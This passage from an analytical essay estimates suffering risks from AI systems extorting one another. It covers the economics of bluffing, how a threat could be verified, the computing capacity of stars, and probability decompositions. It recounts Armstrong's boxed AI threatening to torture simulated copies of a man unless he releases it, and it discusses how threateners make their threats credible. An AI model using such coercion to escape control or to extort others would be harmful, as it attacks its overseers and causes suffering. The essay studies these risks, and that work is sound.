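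In Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging*, the mugger makes an offer, but in another version he threatens to simulate and torture people. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* argues that a policy of refusing all threats works against the threat but not the offer. B could protect itself from both by becoming more doubtful of A's claims as the stakes rose. If B's confidence fell by more than half whenever A doubled the number of minds, A would gain nothing by threatening more of them.

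However, B has less reason for such doubt than Pascal had. The mugger offers no evidence of magic powers, whereas B may be able to see that A controls thousands of star systems. If so, B's doubt that A could carry out the threat should grow sharply only once A threatens to create more minds than its computers could run.

### Why a fake might be enough

B might believe the threat even if A were bluffing. A could invent records of the minds, run a thousand of them and claim a trillion, or imitate the victims itself. Each of these would use less computing power than carrying out the threat.

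In a well-known thought experiment by Stuart Armstrong, an AI confined to a computer asks a man called Dave to let it out. It says that if he refuses, it will create several million perfect, conscious copies of him and torture each one for a thousand subjective years. It will start the copies in the situation Dave was in five minutes ago, and will torture them only if they too refuse. It then asks Dave how sure he is that he is not one of the copies. The threat could therefore frighten someone who cares only about himself, unlike most threats against simulated minds.

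But the AI could be bluffing, because it only needs Dave to believe in the copies. He has seen only text on a screen, and has no evidence that the AI knows enough about his brain to copy it or has the computing power to do so. If he walks away, the AI gains nothing by torturing copies and would do better to plan its next attempt to escape.

B may have reason to give in even if it suspects a bluff. Suppose the threatened harm is as bad for B as losing 100, and giving in is as bad as losing 10. If a share *b* of such threats are bluffs, B's expected loss from refusing is 100(1 − *b*). This exceeds 10 when *b* is below 0.9, so on simple expected value, B should give in unless more than 90% of such threats are bluffs. The same calculation applies to the earlier example in which Alice can destroy Bob's $10,000. *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* suggests that Bob might pay if she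 demanded only $10. He would have to be more than 99.9% sure that she was bluffing before refusal made sense. If she demanded $9,000, refusal would make sense if he thought the chance of a bluff was above 10%.

Doubts about consciousness raise B's willingness to refuse, but they matter less as the stakes grow. The table keeps the demand at 10.

| Harm to B if the minds suffer | Bluffs needed for refusal if B is sure they would suffer | Bluffs needed if B thinks there is a 10% chance they would |
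|---|---|---|
| 20 | More than 50% | None; B should refuse anyway |
| 100 | More than 90% | More than 0% |
| 1,000 | More than 99% | More than 90% |
| 1,000,000 | More than 99.999% | More than 99.99% |

High stakes therefore make bluffing profitable. Suppose ten systems each sincerely threaten B with a harm of 100 unless it gives them 10. B gives in to all of them and loses 100 in total, and no suffering occurs. Eighty bluffers notice this and make the same threat. Only 11% of the threats are now sincere, but B can't tell which, so refusing any one of them carries an expected harm of about 11. That is still more than the 10 demanded, so B gives in to all 90 systems and loses 900. The number of threats has grown ninefold without any suffering occurring.

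If another 20 bluffers join in, fewer than 10% of the threats are sincere, so B should refuse them all. Only ten of the 110 threats then lead to suffering. The bluffs make the average refused threat much less harmful, but without them B would have given in to the ten sincere threateners and nobody would have suffered.

Continuing to refuse could benefit B over time, because the sincere threateners would eventually give up, leaving only bluffers, whom B could ignore. B might also stop paying long before 90% of threats were bluffs. Bluffing is easy, so each payment could attract many more demands. If paying once led to four further payments of 10, B would lose 50 in total by conceding, and should refuse once more than half of the threats were bluffs.

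### When B can ask for proof

Some skeptics expect B to ignore the threat and others expect A to bluff, but both groups assume that B can't verify the threat. Armstrong considers a version in which Dave knows from the AI's design that it is trustworthy. Dave can then no longer assume that the AI is bluffing, which was his best reason for ignoring the threat.

B might bring this about itself by giving in only to threateners that prove they are sincere. In the example with 80 bluffers, its losses would fall from 900 to 100. But sincere threateners would then have a reason to stay, because they could distinguish themselves from bluffers.

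AI systems may be well placed to prove that a threat is real. The openness that could let them demonstrate strength and keep treaties would also let a threatener show that it had the computers, the program and a binding commitment to run it. Baumann suggests that a threatener could faithfully simulate its target to check whether the target had really adopted a surrogate goal. A target could likewise simulate the threatener to check the threat.

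This kind of openness doesn't clearly favor the threatener. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers two agents that can read each other's source code and finds no obvious winner, since either might foresee the other's commitment and give way. Humans may even have an advantage over an AI they can't understand. Some have argued that the party worse at predicting does better, because the other party can verify its commitments. Dave can't confirm anything the AI in the box says, but if the AI can tell that he would always pull the plug, it has no reason to threaten him.

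B might also prefer not to look at the proof, because it would be better off if A couldn't make its threat believable. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that an updateless agent might choose to ignore any evidence that made a threat more credible. A could respond by committing to punish anyone who refused to look, but B would have to look to learn that this commitment was real. Refusing to look is a weaker defense if B can't avoid learning about the threat, for example because it has to predict A's behavior for other reasons. It fails if A has already bound itself to act whether or not B looks.

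If B can tell a real commitment from a fake one, A may bind itself to create real suffering so that B believes the threat. This could add little to A's expected losses, because A carries out the threat only when B refuses. Suppose that creating real minds would leave A 2 units worse off than creating fake ones, and that B gives in 95% of the time. Binding itself to the real version then leaves A only 0.1 units worse off per threat on average, compared with a demand worth 10 units. B's doubts about consciousness could make matters worse by giving A a reason to choose the minds that B is most confident can suffer. If B's theory of consciousness is right, those are also the minds most likely to actually suffer.

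A threatener that had not committed itself to carrying out its threat could still fake the suffering after the target refused. If nobody could check, announcing that it had carried out the threat would help its reputation as much as actually doing so, and would take fewer resources. A threatener indifferent to suffering would therefore have little reason to create real victims unless others could inspect the result or it had already given up the option of faking it.

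## How large could an executed threat be?

A threatener that can't convincingly fake its victims has to create real ones, using matter, energy and computing power that it wanted for something else. If system A wants to fill its galaxies with paperclips, every computer that runs suffering minds leaves it with fewer paperclips. Skeptics therefore expect A to keep any punishment small and to look for a reason to stop once system B has refused.

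A system with rivals loses more by carrying out a punishment. B would have a strong motive to destroy the computers, so A would have to guard them, and a third system might attack A's other territory in the meantime. If all of them were still expanding into space, A might also fall permanently behind.

### How much would a rational threatener risk?

As explained earlier, A gains on average from making a threat only if *Pg* is greater than (1 − *P*)*c*, where *P* is the chance that B gives in, *g* is A's gain if B does, and *c* is A's loss from carrying out the threat. So *c* must be less than *Pg*/(1 − *P*). The table shows this limit for a demand worth 1% of all the resources that anyone can reach.

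| Chance that B gives in | Most that A could threaten to spend | Average spending on punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Just under 1% | Just under 0.5% |
| 90% | Just under 9% | Just under 0.9% |
| 99% | Just under 99% | Just under 0.99% |

If A is 99% sure that B will give in, A can rationally threaten to spend almost all resources on punishing B in order to gain 1% of them, though A would have to own almost everything already. A would have to carry out the threat only one time in a hundred, so its average spending would stay below 1% of all resources. For any profitable threat, average spending on punishment, (1 − *P*)*c*, can't exceed the average gain, *Pg*, where *P* is the probability that B gives in, *c* is what A spends if B refuses, and *g* is what A gains if B gives in.

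*Convergence and Compromise* describes a hypothetical future in which executed threats use up 1% of all resources. If every threatener were rational and well informed, this would happen only if targets handed over more than 1% of all resources on average.

The limit is looser when demands are larger. Suppose A and B each own half of everything, and A threatens to spend its whole half on punishment unless B hands over the other half. If B gives in 60% of the time, then on average A gains 30% of all resources and spends 20% on punishment. An agent that valued its first galaxies much more than its last would be less willing to take this gamble, because it could lose everything it had.

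### Is a bigger threat better?

A rational threatener doesn't have to threaten as much as the limit allows. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, points out that a successful promise has to be carried out, while a threat has to be carried out only if it fails. Someone who promises more than necessary therefore has to deliver the excess, but someone who threatens to set off a grenade when tear gas would have been enough loses nothing if the other person complies.

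The risk that a threat will fail is a reason to make it smaller. In Schelling's model, the threatener can commit to a chance of punishment instead of certain punishment. Suppose B gains 1 by defying A and escaping punishment but loses 9 if A punishes it. Any chance of punishment above 10% is then enough to make B comply. A gains 1 if B complies and loses 20 if it punishes B. Suppose also that one threat in ten fails for reasons unrelated to its size. If A commits to certain punishment, it loses 1.1 on average. If it commits to only a 20% chance, it gains 0.5 on average. Schelling notes that a fixed punishment one fifth as large would have much the same effect.

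This helps the skeptic, because a very painful threat can take few resources to carry out. In the earlier example, each unit spent on suffering harmed B as much as losing 100 units, so A could demand 1% of all resources by threatening to spend just over 0.01%. If B refused one time in a hundred, A would spend on average about one millionth of all resources.

However, Schelling's model assumes that once a threat is large enough to work at all, making it larger does not make it more likely to succeed. Schelling compares this to a world with only two kinds of burglar, those who steal for money and are always deterred by the expected punishment, and those who steal for fun and never are. If burglars instead differ by degrees in how easily they are deterred, a higher chance of punishment deters more of them. Suppose A demands 10, and a threat that would cost it 1 to carry out works 90% of the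 time, while one that would cost it 5 works 95% of the time. A prefers the larger threat because it is worth 9.25 on average, compared with 8.9 for the smaller one. But A's average spending on punishment rises from 0.1 to 0.25.

Schelling also observes that bigger threats may cost more to prepare. Someone who has to show the victim a weapon will choose tear gas over a grenade if tear gas is cheaper. Cost would give system A little reason for restraint if it could run suffering minds on computers it already owns.

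### When the limit fails

The limit on average spending assumes that A has estimated *P* correctly. If A thinks B will give in 99% of the time, it might threaten to spend nearly 99% of all resources to gain 1%. If the true figure is 90%, A will spend 9.9% on average, eleven times its average gain. The same nine-point error matters much less when A is less confident. If A thinks the chance is 50% when it is really 41%, it will threaten to spend at most 1%, and its average spending will be about 1.4 times its average gain.

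A superintelligence would presumably make fewer such errors than a human government. But if its accuracy makes it nearly certain that its threats will succeed, it has more reason to make enormous ones, and a small mistake could then be disastrous. Schelling points out that, besides misjudgments and clashing commitments, a threat may fail because the target has lost the ability to comply and the threatener doesn't know it.

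A might discover the mistake after binding itself but before doing any harm. It would then withdraw if it could still change its commitment, but otherwise it would have to spend everything it had threatened to spend.

The limit also applies only to A's net loss, and a reputation for ruthlessness can make up for part of what A spends on punishment. A's total spending still can't exceed its expected gain from all its threats combined, but A may spend far more on punishing the first refusal than the disputed prize is worth.

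Even this broader limit disappears if A wants to punish B as an end in itself. The Center for Reducing Suffering, which researches s-risks, includes sadism and retributivism (the desire for vengeance) among the motives that could lead to them. It points to the extraordinary cruelty of past and present penal systems, and argues that war tends to strengthen such motives. An AI system needn't share these motives, but it could acquire a desire to punish from its training or adopt one to make its threats believable. It might then keep punishing B for as long as it preferred this to other uses of the same resources.

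### How many minds could a star support?

A punishment could use a negligible share of a civilization's resources and still cause more suffering than there has ever been on Earth. Estimating how much computation one star could power gives a rough sense of the scale. Physicists have studied such computation for Dyson spheres, hypothetical structures that surround a star and capture its light.

Scharf and Witkowski (2023), in *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone From the Bottom Up with Computational Zones*, consider a structure that captures the Sun's output with 90% efficiency and runs at about room temperature. They apply the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed for an irreversible operation on one bit of information. Under this limit, the structure could perform at most about 10^47 bit operations a second, or perhaps 10^44 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to measure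 computing power.

*Dyson Spheres* (2020) also gives about 10^47 operations a second for a typical design, and 10^49 for a very large, cold one around the Sun. Some designs nest shells so that the outer ones can reuse waste heat. But Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, found that nesting gives little or no advantage for computation.

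An investigation for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, concluded that 10^15 FLOP a second is more likely than not enough to match the human brain's abilities. At that rate, 10^44 FLOP a second could run 10^29 minds. This is a theoretical ceiling that assumes matching the brain's abilities is enough to create a mind that can suffer.

Newberry (2021) makes a more cautious estimate in *How many lives does the future hold?* Newberry assumes that a digital mind needs about 20 watts, roughly as much as a human brain, and that only 1% of the Sun's output is available for such minds. That would still be enough for about 10^23 of them. Together, they would have more than three quadrillion years of experience every second. Newberry puts the number of humans who have ever lived at around 100 billion. Even if each had lived to 80, their lives would add up to only 8 trillion years.

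Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, roughly estimates that all animal brains since the first neurons have performed 10^41 FLOP. Cotra assumes 10^21 creatures alive at any one time, each with about the computing power of a nematode worm, over about 10^16 seconds. The table compares this total with Newberry's estimates, assuming that each digital mind performs 10^15 FLOP a second.

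| Energy used | Digital minds it could run | Time to match all animal brains so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the sunlight reaching Earth | About 10^14 | About 30,000 years |
| 1% of the Sun's output | About 10^23 | About 17 minutes |
| 1% of the output of the Milky Way's stars | About 10^34 | About a hundred-millionth of a second |

Computation is only a rough measure of suffering. Much of the animal total comes from tiny creatures that may feel nothing, and animals that can suffer don't do so all the time, so the comparison probably overstates how much suffering there has been on Earth. The larger uncertainty is whether the digital minds would feel anything. If they did, a punishment that used 1% of one star's output could become an s-risk in less than an hour, though a threatener confined to Earth would probably need much longer.

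Even if the skeptic is right that an executed threat would use only a small share of resources, it could still cause a lot of suffering. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so in a civilization spanning the galaxy, carrying out the threat to spend 0.01% of all resources would use the output of about 10 million stars. How much that share should count relative to everything else in the civilization is a separate moral question.

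### Would the punishment end?

Using 0.01% of a star's output for five billion years, about the time left before the Sun becomes a red giant, takes as much energy as using all of it for 500,000 years. A slow punishment gives B more time to attack the computers or reach an agreement, but it also lets A stop early if B gives in, which a threatener that cares about its resources would value.

How long A keeps punishing B should depend on whether it still expects B to give in. In an invented example, A loses 1 for each century it punishes B and would gain 12 if B gave in. A thinks B is equally likely to be stubborn, and never give in, or flexible, with a 50% chance of giving in during any given century. The first century of punishment therefore has a 25% chance of success, which makes A's expected gain from B giving in 3. Each time B holds out, A becomes more confident that B is stubborn, so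 the expected gain falls to 2 in the second century, 1.2 in the third and about 0.67 in the fourth. Because 0.67 is less than the 1 A would lose, A stops after three centuries, which is very short compared with the life of a star but long enough for astronomical suffering.

If A has bound itself to punish B indefinitely, the same evidence won't make it stop. *Convergence and Compromise* mostly considers groups bargaining over claims to resources that nobody has reached yet, before they have settled much of space. A could therefore commit galaxies to a punishment that would begin millions of years later and might continue until the last stars burned out, which Newberry estimates will happen around ten trillion years from now. The delay would give both sides plenty of time to find a better arrangement, if A's commitment allowed it to accept one.

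Commitments can include a way out. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), which contains the renegotiation proof described earlier, studies programs that list the outcomes they would accept in place of the default one. If the lists overlap, a rule selects an outcome that appears on both. A can't create this kind of way out alone, because B's list must include the outcome too.

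A might worry that letting B end the punishment easily would encourage it to refuse first and negotiate later. A could prevent this by agreeing to stop only if B met the original demand and also compensated A for carrying out the punishment so far. B would then gain nothing by waiting, but could still change its mind if it had refused because it thought A was bluffing. The offer wouldn't help if B had a strict policy of refusing threats, or no longer had what A wanted.

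A time limit would end the punishment in those cases too. If threatening a century of suffering would make nearly every target comply, A gains little by threatening an eternity, and far less is lost with a century if something goes wrong. A careful threatener would therefore include a limit, but one that committed itself in a hurry, or was almost certain that B would give in, might not.

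## How likely is the whole pathway once its steps are combined?

The pathway has several steps, the last of which is carrying out a threat on an astronomical scale, and it fails if any step fails. One can estimate its probability by giving each step a probability, assuming all the earlier steps have happened, and multiplying these together. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the method.

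| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Several agents have comparable power | 0.5 | 50% |
| One of them cares about suffering | 0.5 | 25% |
| Bargaining with it fails, or a rival tries to extort it | 0.2 | 5% |
| The rival threatens suffering and not something else | 0.2 | 1% |
| The rival carries out the threat | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| The suffering is astronomical | 0.1 | 0.01% |

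Multiplying the six factors gives 1 in 10,000. Doubling every factor would raise the result 64-fold, to 0.64%, and halving every factor would lower it to 1 in 640,000. Careful people could easily differ that much about each step, so the product is not an estimate of the real risk. But it does show where disagreement matters. Becoming certain of the first two steps would only quadruple the result, while becoming certain of the other four would multiply it by 2,500.

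### One dominant system or many?

A single system that controlled everything would have no rival to threaten. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have modeled how likely this outcome is. In their model, the first powerful system prepares an attack on all its potential rivals, while the second, which starts later, prepares a defense. The first system wins outright if its attack is ready before the second system's defense.

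In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, the lag averages 60 units of time, the attack 6 and the defense 3, and a single winner is almost certain. In another, the lag averages 15, the attack 30 and the defense 3, and the chance of a single winner is about 0.3%. They lean toward assumptions that favor a single winner. In cyberwarfare, for example, an attacker needs to find only one weakness the defender has missed. But a defender with enough resources might find nearly all of its weaknesses, and the lag should shrink as more projects compete.

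According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*, the United States had about 75% of the world's AI chip cluster performance in May 2025, and China had 15%. Chatham House argues that recent trends may make it harder for one or two actors to dominate the AI industry. In the model, though, even a lead of a few weeks could produce a single winner if an attack took only days.

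Several powerful systems might also exist for a while and then give way to one. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* argues that different groups are unlikely to gain a decisive advantage at different times without one of them using it to entrench its power. In *Pause at least after unipolarity*, Matolcsi (2026) expects one power or coalition to gain a lasting worldwide monopoly on violence, probably within our lifetime. Otherwise, Matolcsi argues, hostile powers would have to point ever better weapons at each other forever without the balance breaking.

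A commenter on Matolcsi's article cited AI researcher Richard Ngo's suggestion that a single dominant power may seem natural only because centralized solutions are easier to imagine. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* observes that most scenarios in which AGI arrives within a few years lean toward centralization. The commenter also cited Bertrand Russell's prediction, made around 1950, that the century would end in world government, global war or population collapse. Matolcsi replied that military technology advanced less than Russell expected, and that AI will speed it up again. History gives some support to both sides. The Holy Roman Empire contained about 300 sovereign states in 1648, and only about seven cover the same territory today, but the world still has many governments.

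Even if one system came to dominate Earth, conflict could still lead to astronomical suffering. Systems might make binding threats before the winner emerged, or the winner might later meet a civilization from elsewhere. Clifton and colleagues are concerned about wars between civilizations, among other conflicts.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think humanity would be safer with many systems than with one, provided that lasting conflict between them is rare. Suppose each new system has a 10% chance of sharing human values. A single system would probably not share them, but about a tenth of a large population would, and those systems could act as humanity's advocates. They might also care about suffering, which would make them targets. The first two steps of the pathway are linked, because a larger number of powerful systems makes it more likely that at least one cares about suffering.

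### Evidence on the later steps

Researchers know much more about how bargaining can fail than about how often it would. Clifton maps the causes in a fault tree, a diagram of the ways something could go wrong. Bargaining could fail because of hidden information alone, or an inability to make binding promises, clashing commitments, or an agent that loses nothing from conflict. Rarer causes include a prize that the agents can neither divide nor allocate by lottery, and an agent's fear that others will punish it for cooperating. If each of the four main causes had an independent 5% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one would be about 19%. At 1% each, it would be about 4%. Nobody has evidence that could show which estimate is closer to the truth for superintelligences.

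There is even less evidence on whether a threatener would threaten suffering rather than destruction. That depends on how much leverage each threat gives, which nobody has measured.

Data on how often threateners carry out their threats are scarce too. Sechser's article on threats between states doesn't report this rate, and the earlier model of a threatener unsure of its target gave rates from 5% to 50%, depending on how much the threatener lost by punishing. A superintelligence that could predict its targets well might carry out a much smaller share of its threats.

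The last step depends on how many minds a system could create and whether they would be conscious. A system that controlled a single star could probably create minds on an astronomical scale with a small share of the star's energy, so scale would be a weak obstacle once the rivals had spread into space. Whether those minds would feel anything is much less certain. Someone who is convinced that digital minds can't suffer should assign this step a probability close to zero, unless the threatener could create biological victims on the same scale.

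### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance of passing each stage, for a combined chance of about 2%. Yudkowsky discussed the forecast in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* after Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's method implied that Trump then had a 25% chance, but prediction markets put it at 74%, and Trump went on to win the nomination.

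Yudkowsky identifies three errors in this kind of reasoning. People don't adjust their estimates for later stages enough when they imagine the earlier ones have happened. They overlook other routes to the same result. They are also reluctant to give any stage a very high probability, so a long enough list of stages can make almost anything look unlikely.

Yudkowsky's targets included Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied that he had taken the earlier stages into account and had included only one route because he thought it was far more likely than the others. He also wanted to see more examples of the method before anyone called it a fallacy. Another comment pointed out that it is hard to take earlier stages into account. Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that freezing and storage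 would go well. If they did, a likely explanation would be that cryonics had become a big, successful industry, which would also improve the odds of revival.

Conflict between AI systems could have shared causes of this kind. Suppose superintelligence has a 20% chance of arriving chaotically, with systems hastily making binding commitments, and an 80% chance of arriving in an orderly way.

| Step | If chaotic | If orderly | Average |
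|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining fails or a rival tries extortion | 60% | 10% | 20% |
| The rival threatens suffering | 60% | 10% | 20% |
| The rival carries out the threat | 30% | 5% | 10% |
| All three | 10.8% | 0.05% | 2.2% |

The average probabilities of the separate steps match the earlier numbers, and multiplying them gives 0.4%. But the true chance of all three is 2.2%, more than five times as high, because a failure of bargaining is evidence of a chaotic transition. It raises the probability of such a transition from 20% to 60%, which makes the next step 40% likely instead of 20%.

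Multiplying the steps' probabilities as if they were independent can also make the whole pathway seem too likely. A target that cares a lot about suffering is more exposed to threats to cause it, but also more likely to give in, so a rival would have less reason to carry them out. Likewise, systems able to fill galaxies with minds would probably have had time to become good at making treaties that prevent conflict.

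### How long should the list be?

More recently, a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog divided the risk of human extinction or disempowerment by AI into five stages and arrived at a probability of 2.6%. He knew about the multiple-stage fallacy, but said he had conditioned each stage on the earlier ones, and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply. Max Harms, who works on alignment at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that people can say they have conditioned on earlier stages without having done so properly.

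Harms also showed that the method can make a catastrophe look likely. To survive the next hundred years with superintelligence, humanity must survive each year. If its chance of surviving each year is 99%, which may sound reasonable, it has a 63% chance of dying out within the century. The result depends heavily on whether someone breaks the disaster or humanity's survival into stages.

A skeptic could lengthen the list for the conflict pathway too, but shouldn't do so by requiring the target to believe the threat. A target that doubts a sincere threat is more likely to refuse it, and refusal is what leads to the harm. The skeptic might require the target to believe that the threatener has the computers, has bound itself, would run the minds and would make them suffer. At 70% each, these four conditions would wrongly cut the product from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 42,000.

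Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) deals with these problems more openly than most papers. It estimates the chance that power-seeking AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. The argument has six steps, from the feasibility of building such systems to the claim that losing power to them would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gives the steps probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%.

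Carlsmith then restated the argument in three steps and made sure it still gave about 5%. He warns that a short list can mislead too, by hiding how many things have to happen. He would also add a percentage point or two for routes the six steps leave out. When he tried low and high values for every step, the answer ranged from about 1% to 40%. By May 2022, his own estimate had risen above 10%. Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, praised the report but thought 5% was much too low.

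The same check works on the conflict pathway. The numbers in the first table give a 1% chance that someone threatens a powerful rival with suffering, and then a 1% chance that the threat leads to astronomical suffering. Anyone who finds either figure absurd would need to change at least one of the six factors.

Another problem, which Bates raises in *Dissolving AI Risk*, is that averages can mislead when the probabilities are very uncertain. Suppose the last two factors in the first table are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0.19 or 0.01, so each still averages 0.1. Their product averages 0.01, but three times out of four it is below 0.002. Most of the average comes from the one case in which both factors are high.

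### Other routes and repeated disputes

The table also leaves out some ways to reach the same result. A system might punish a rival out of spite without demanding anything, or a war fought for territory might create suffering minds as a by-product. The probabilities of these routes would have to be added to the total. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* argues that adding can mislead as easily as multiplying. If someone slightly overestimates the probability of each of many routes, the total can be much too high.

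*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes* describes how to guard against both errors by comparing one risk with all other possible futures and making the probabilities add up to 100%. Someone who gave executed threats a probability of 1 in 10,000 would then have to divide the remaining 99.99% among futures such as a single dominant system, lasting peace, extortion that always succeeds and wars that create no new suffering. If any of those shares looked too large, the 1 in 10,000 estimate might be too low.

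The table covers only one dispute, and powerful systems might have many. If there are several powerful systems and one of them cares about suffering, the last four steps have a combined chance of 0.04% per dispute. Over 1,000 independent disputes, the chance that at least one would end in astronomical suffering is about 33%. Including the chance of the first two steps lowers this to about 8%, which is more than 800 times the original result.

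However, the disputes probably wouldn't be independent. Two systems that had signed a reliable treaty could meet a thousand times with hardly more risk than if they met once. If they had instead made a habit of extortion, one executed threat would make others more likely. The number of disputes therefore matters less than how often systems with new values or policies meet.

### What people who have studied the problem expect

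Nobody appears to have published a probability for the whole pathway. In *Are there cause priortizations estimates for s-risks?*, a forum discussion, one respondent knew of no public estimates for any s-risk. The respondent added that researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk consider conflict between AGIs the most concerning s-risk, but that their posts alone may not fully explain why.

*How likely are s-risks* asked the question directly. The reply said there was no consensus and gave no number. It described a common view that s-risks are very unlikely compared with either extinction or successful alignment, though the respondent thought they could happen in more ways than people used to assume. The respondent was particularly worried about a sadistic person controlling an obedient superintelligence, which would not require conflict between AI systems. The questioner then asked for even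 a rough guess, such as one in a thousand or one in a million.

Researchers have mostly published verbal judgments rather than probabilities. DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict, but thinks the usual arguments for this are overconfident. Kokotajlo considers a scenario in which AI systems take over the world and are only as good as humans at handling threats. He thinks that by far the most likely result is that they would squabble, perhaps fight occasionally, and eventually form a stable government, but he still considers the risk unacceptably high. Both judgments are compatible with a wide range of probabilities, since an outcome can be called likely at 70% or at 99.99%. Soto's figure of below 50% is for whether most superintelligences could easily avoid commitment races, and saying that they could not is a much weaker claim than saying that they would cause astronomical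 suffering.

Other authors don't try to estimate the probability. Clifton and colleagues assume without argument that the expected losses from catastrophic conflict are large enough to be worth thinking about. They expect most disagreement to be about how likely and how large such conflicts would be. *Convergence and Compromise* works out what would follow if executed threats used a small but meaningful share of resources, but doesn't say how likely that is. In a summary of that work, Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* says it "might be quite hard" to prevent threats, but a future with many threats could still have few that anyone carries out.

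Carlsmith gives two reasons to distrust his own estimate, and both apply at least as strongly here. He suspects that detailed stories about the future are generally wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them had considered. He also notes that the people he talks to most about AI risk are heavily selected for being worried about it. Far fewer people have written about threats between superintelligences than about AI risk in general, and many of those few work for organizations that exist to prevent s-risks.

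## Could rare executed threats still account for most expected suffering?

Someone who thinks the conflict pathway is very unlikely may still have reason to worry about it. Expected suffering is the suffering in each possible future, multiplied by that future's probability and added up, so a very unlikely future can account for most of it if it contains enough suffering. Similarly, a great earthquake that hits a city once every 500 years may do more damage than all the tremors in between.

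"Executed threats are rare" could mean that threateners seldom carry out their threats, that few possible futures contain an executed threat, or that executed threats contribute little to expected suffering. Most of the skeptical arguments concern how often agents make threats and how often they act on them, and don't show that executed threats contribute little to expected suffering.

Suppose AI systems make a million threats and carry out 100 of them. That is only one threat in 10,000, but if nothing else causes suffering, those 100 threats cause all of it. Or suppose there are 1,000 equally likely futures and only one contains executed threats. If that future contains 5,000 units of suffering and each of the others contains one unit, it accounts for 83% of expected suffering. If it contains only 500 units, it accounts for 33%.

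### If executed threats used 1% of all resources

In work for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill calculate how much value a future would lose if executed threats used 1% of all resources in the worst possible way. If bad things weigh as much as good things, the future loses two percentage points of its value, one because that 1% produces nothing good and another because it produces something equally bad. If bad things weigh 100 times as much, the harm from that 1% outweighs all the good the other 99% could produce, and the future's value is negative.

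More generally, suppose executed threats use a share *s* of resources and bad things weigh *w* times as much as good ones. If putting all resources to their best use is worth 1, the future is worth at most (1 − *s*) − *ws*. When *s* is 1%, this is negative if *w* is above 99. But the other 99% of resources may produce far less value than they could. In *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill estimates that if humanity survives, the future will on average be worth 5% to 10% of what it could be. If the other resources produced a tenth of the value they could, a weight of 10 would make the total negative.

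As noted earlier, a high weight can reflect a moral judgment, a guess that torment would take few resources to create, or both.

However, the calculation describes a future in which threateners carry out such threats, and doesn't estimate how likely that future is. If its probability is 1 in 10,000, as in the earlier illustration, the expected loss is only about 0.01% of the value of the best future, even if bad things weigh 100 times as much as good ones. So executed threats could ruin any future in which they occurred and still make little difference to the expected value of the future.

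### How the result depends on what makes a future good

The 1% calculation assumes that twice as many resources, used in the same way, always produce twice as much value. Many people would disagree, perhaps because they think that a free and happy civilization around the Sun would already achieve most of what anyone could hope for, and that filling more galaxies would add little. *No easy eutopia*, a companion essay to *Convergence and Compromise*, examines views on which there is a limit to how good a future can be.

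On some of these views, the limit applies to the good minus the bad. A civilization spread across 10^22 stars, roughly the number humanity's descendants could ever affect, could then use 1% of them for torment and still be very close to the limit.

Other views limit the value of the good and the bad separately and then add the two. Once the good has reached its limit, more of it can't make up for anything bad. If flourishing around one star gets halfway to the upper limit, and the view treats good and bad symmetrically, torment around one star gets halfway to the lower limit. Torment around one star in 10^22 would then destroy half the value of an otherwise perfect future.

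The table assumes that all the other stars go to their best use and that good and bad weigh equally. The best future is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0. In the last row, each star devoted to torment subtracts 0.5.

| View of value | Threats use one star | Threats use 1% of stars |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | Almost 1 | 0.98 |
| Upper limit, applied after subtracting bad from good | Almost 1 | Almost 1 |
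| Upper and lower limits, applied separately | 0.5 | About 0 |
| Upper limit on good, no limit on bad, counted separately | 0.5 | About −5 × 10^19 |

*No easy eutopia* suggests that the view in the last row may be the least implausible of those with an upper limit. It objects that subtracting first can make tiny changes matter far too much. Suppose millions of galaxies of torment cancel out an even larger number of happy ones. Adding one happy civilization around a single star would then turn a future no better than extinction into a nearly perfect one. But counting separately raises the problem of what to count. A life with one terrible year and 80 good ones contains something bad if one counts years, but may contain nothing bad if one counts whole lives.

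An upper limit also makes little difference if it applies to the universe as a whole and there are vast numbers of alien civilizations. Humanity can then change the total only slightly, and over such a small range even a curve that eventually flattens out is almost straight.

Someone who is unsure which view is right could average their scores. In an example from Forethought, three views get equal weight, and on all of them extinction scores 0 and the best feasible future scores 1. The worst feasible future scores −1 on two views but −10,000 on the third, which has no lower limit. Its average score is −3,334, so a gamble between the best and worst futures would be worse than extinction if the chance of the worst exceeded about 1 in 3,335. But this depends on giving the best future the same score on every view. If each view is instead rescaled so that the worst future scores −1, the best future's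 average score is about 0.67, and the threshold rises to 40%.

These disagreements affect how much value executed threats would destroy. They matter less for estimating what share of expected suffering comes from threats, because that only requires comparing suffering from threats with suffering from other causes.

### When executed threats would dominate

Let *P* be the probability of a future with executed threats, *s* the share of resources those threats use, and *i* the intensity of the suffering, meaning the amount produced per unit of resources. Executed threats account for most expected suffering if *P* × *s* × *i* exceeds the expected suffering from all other sources.

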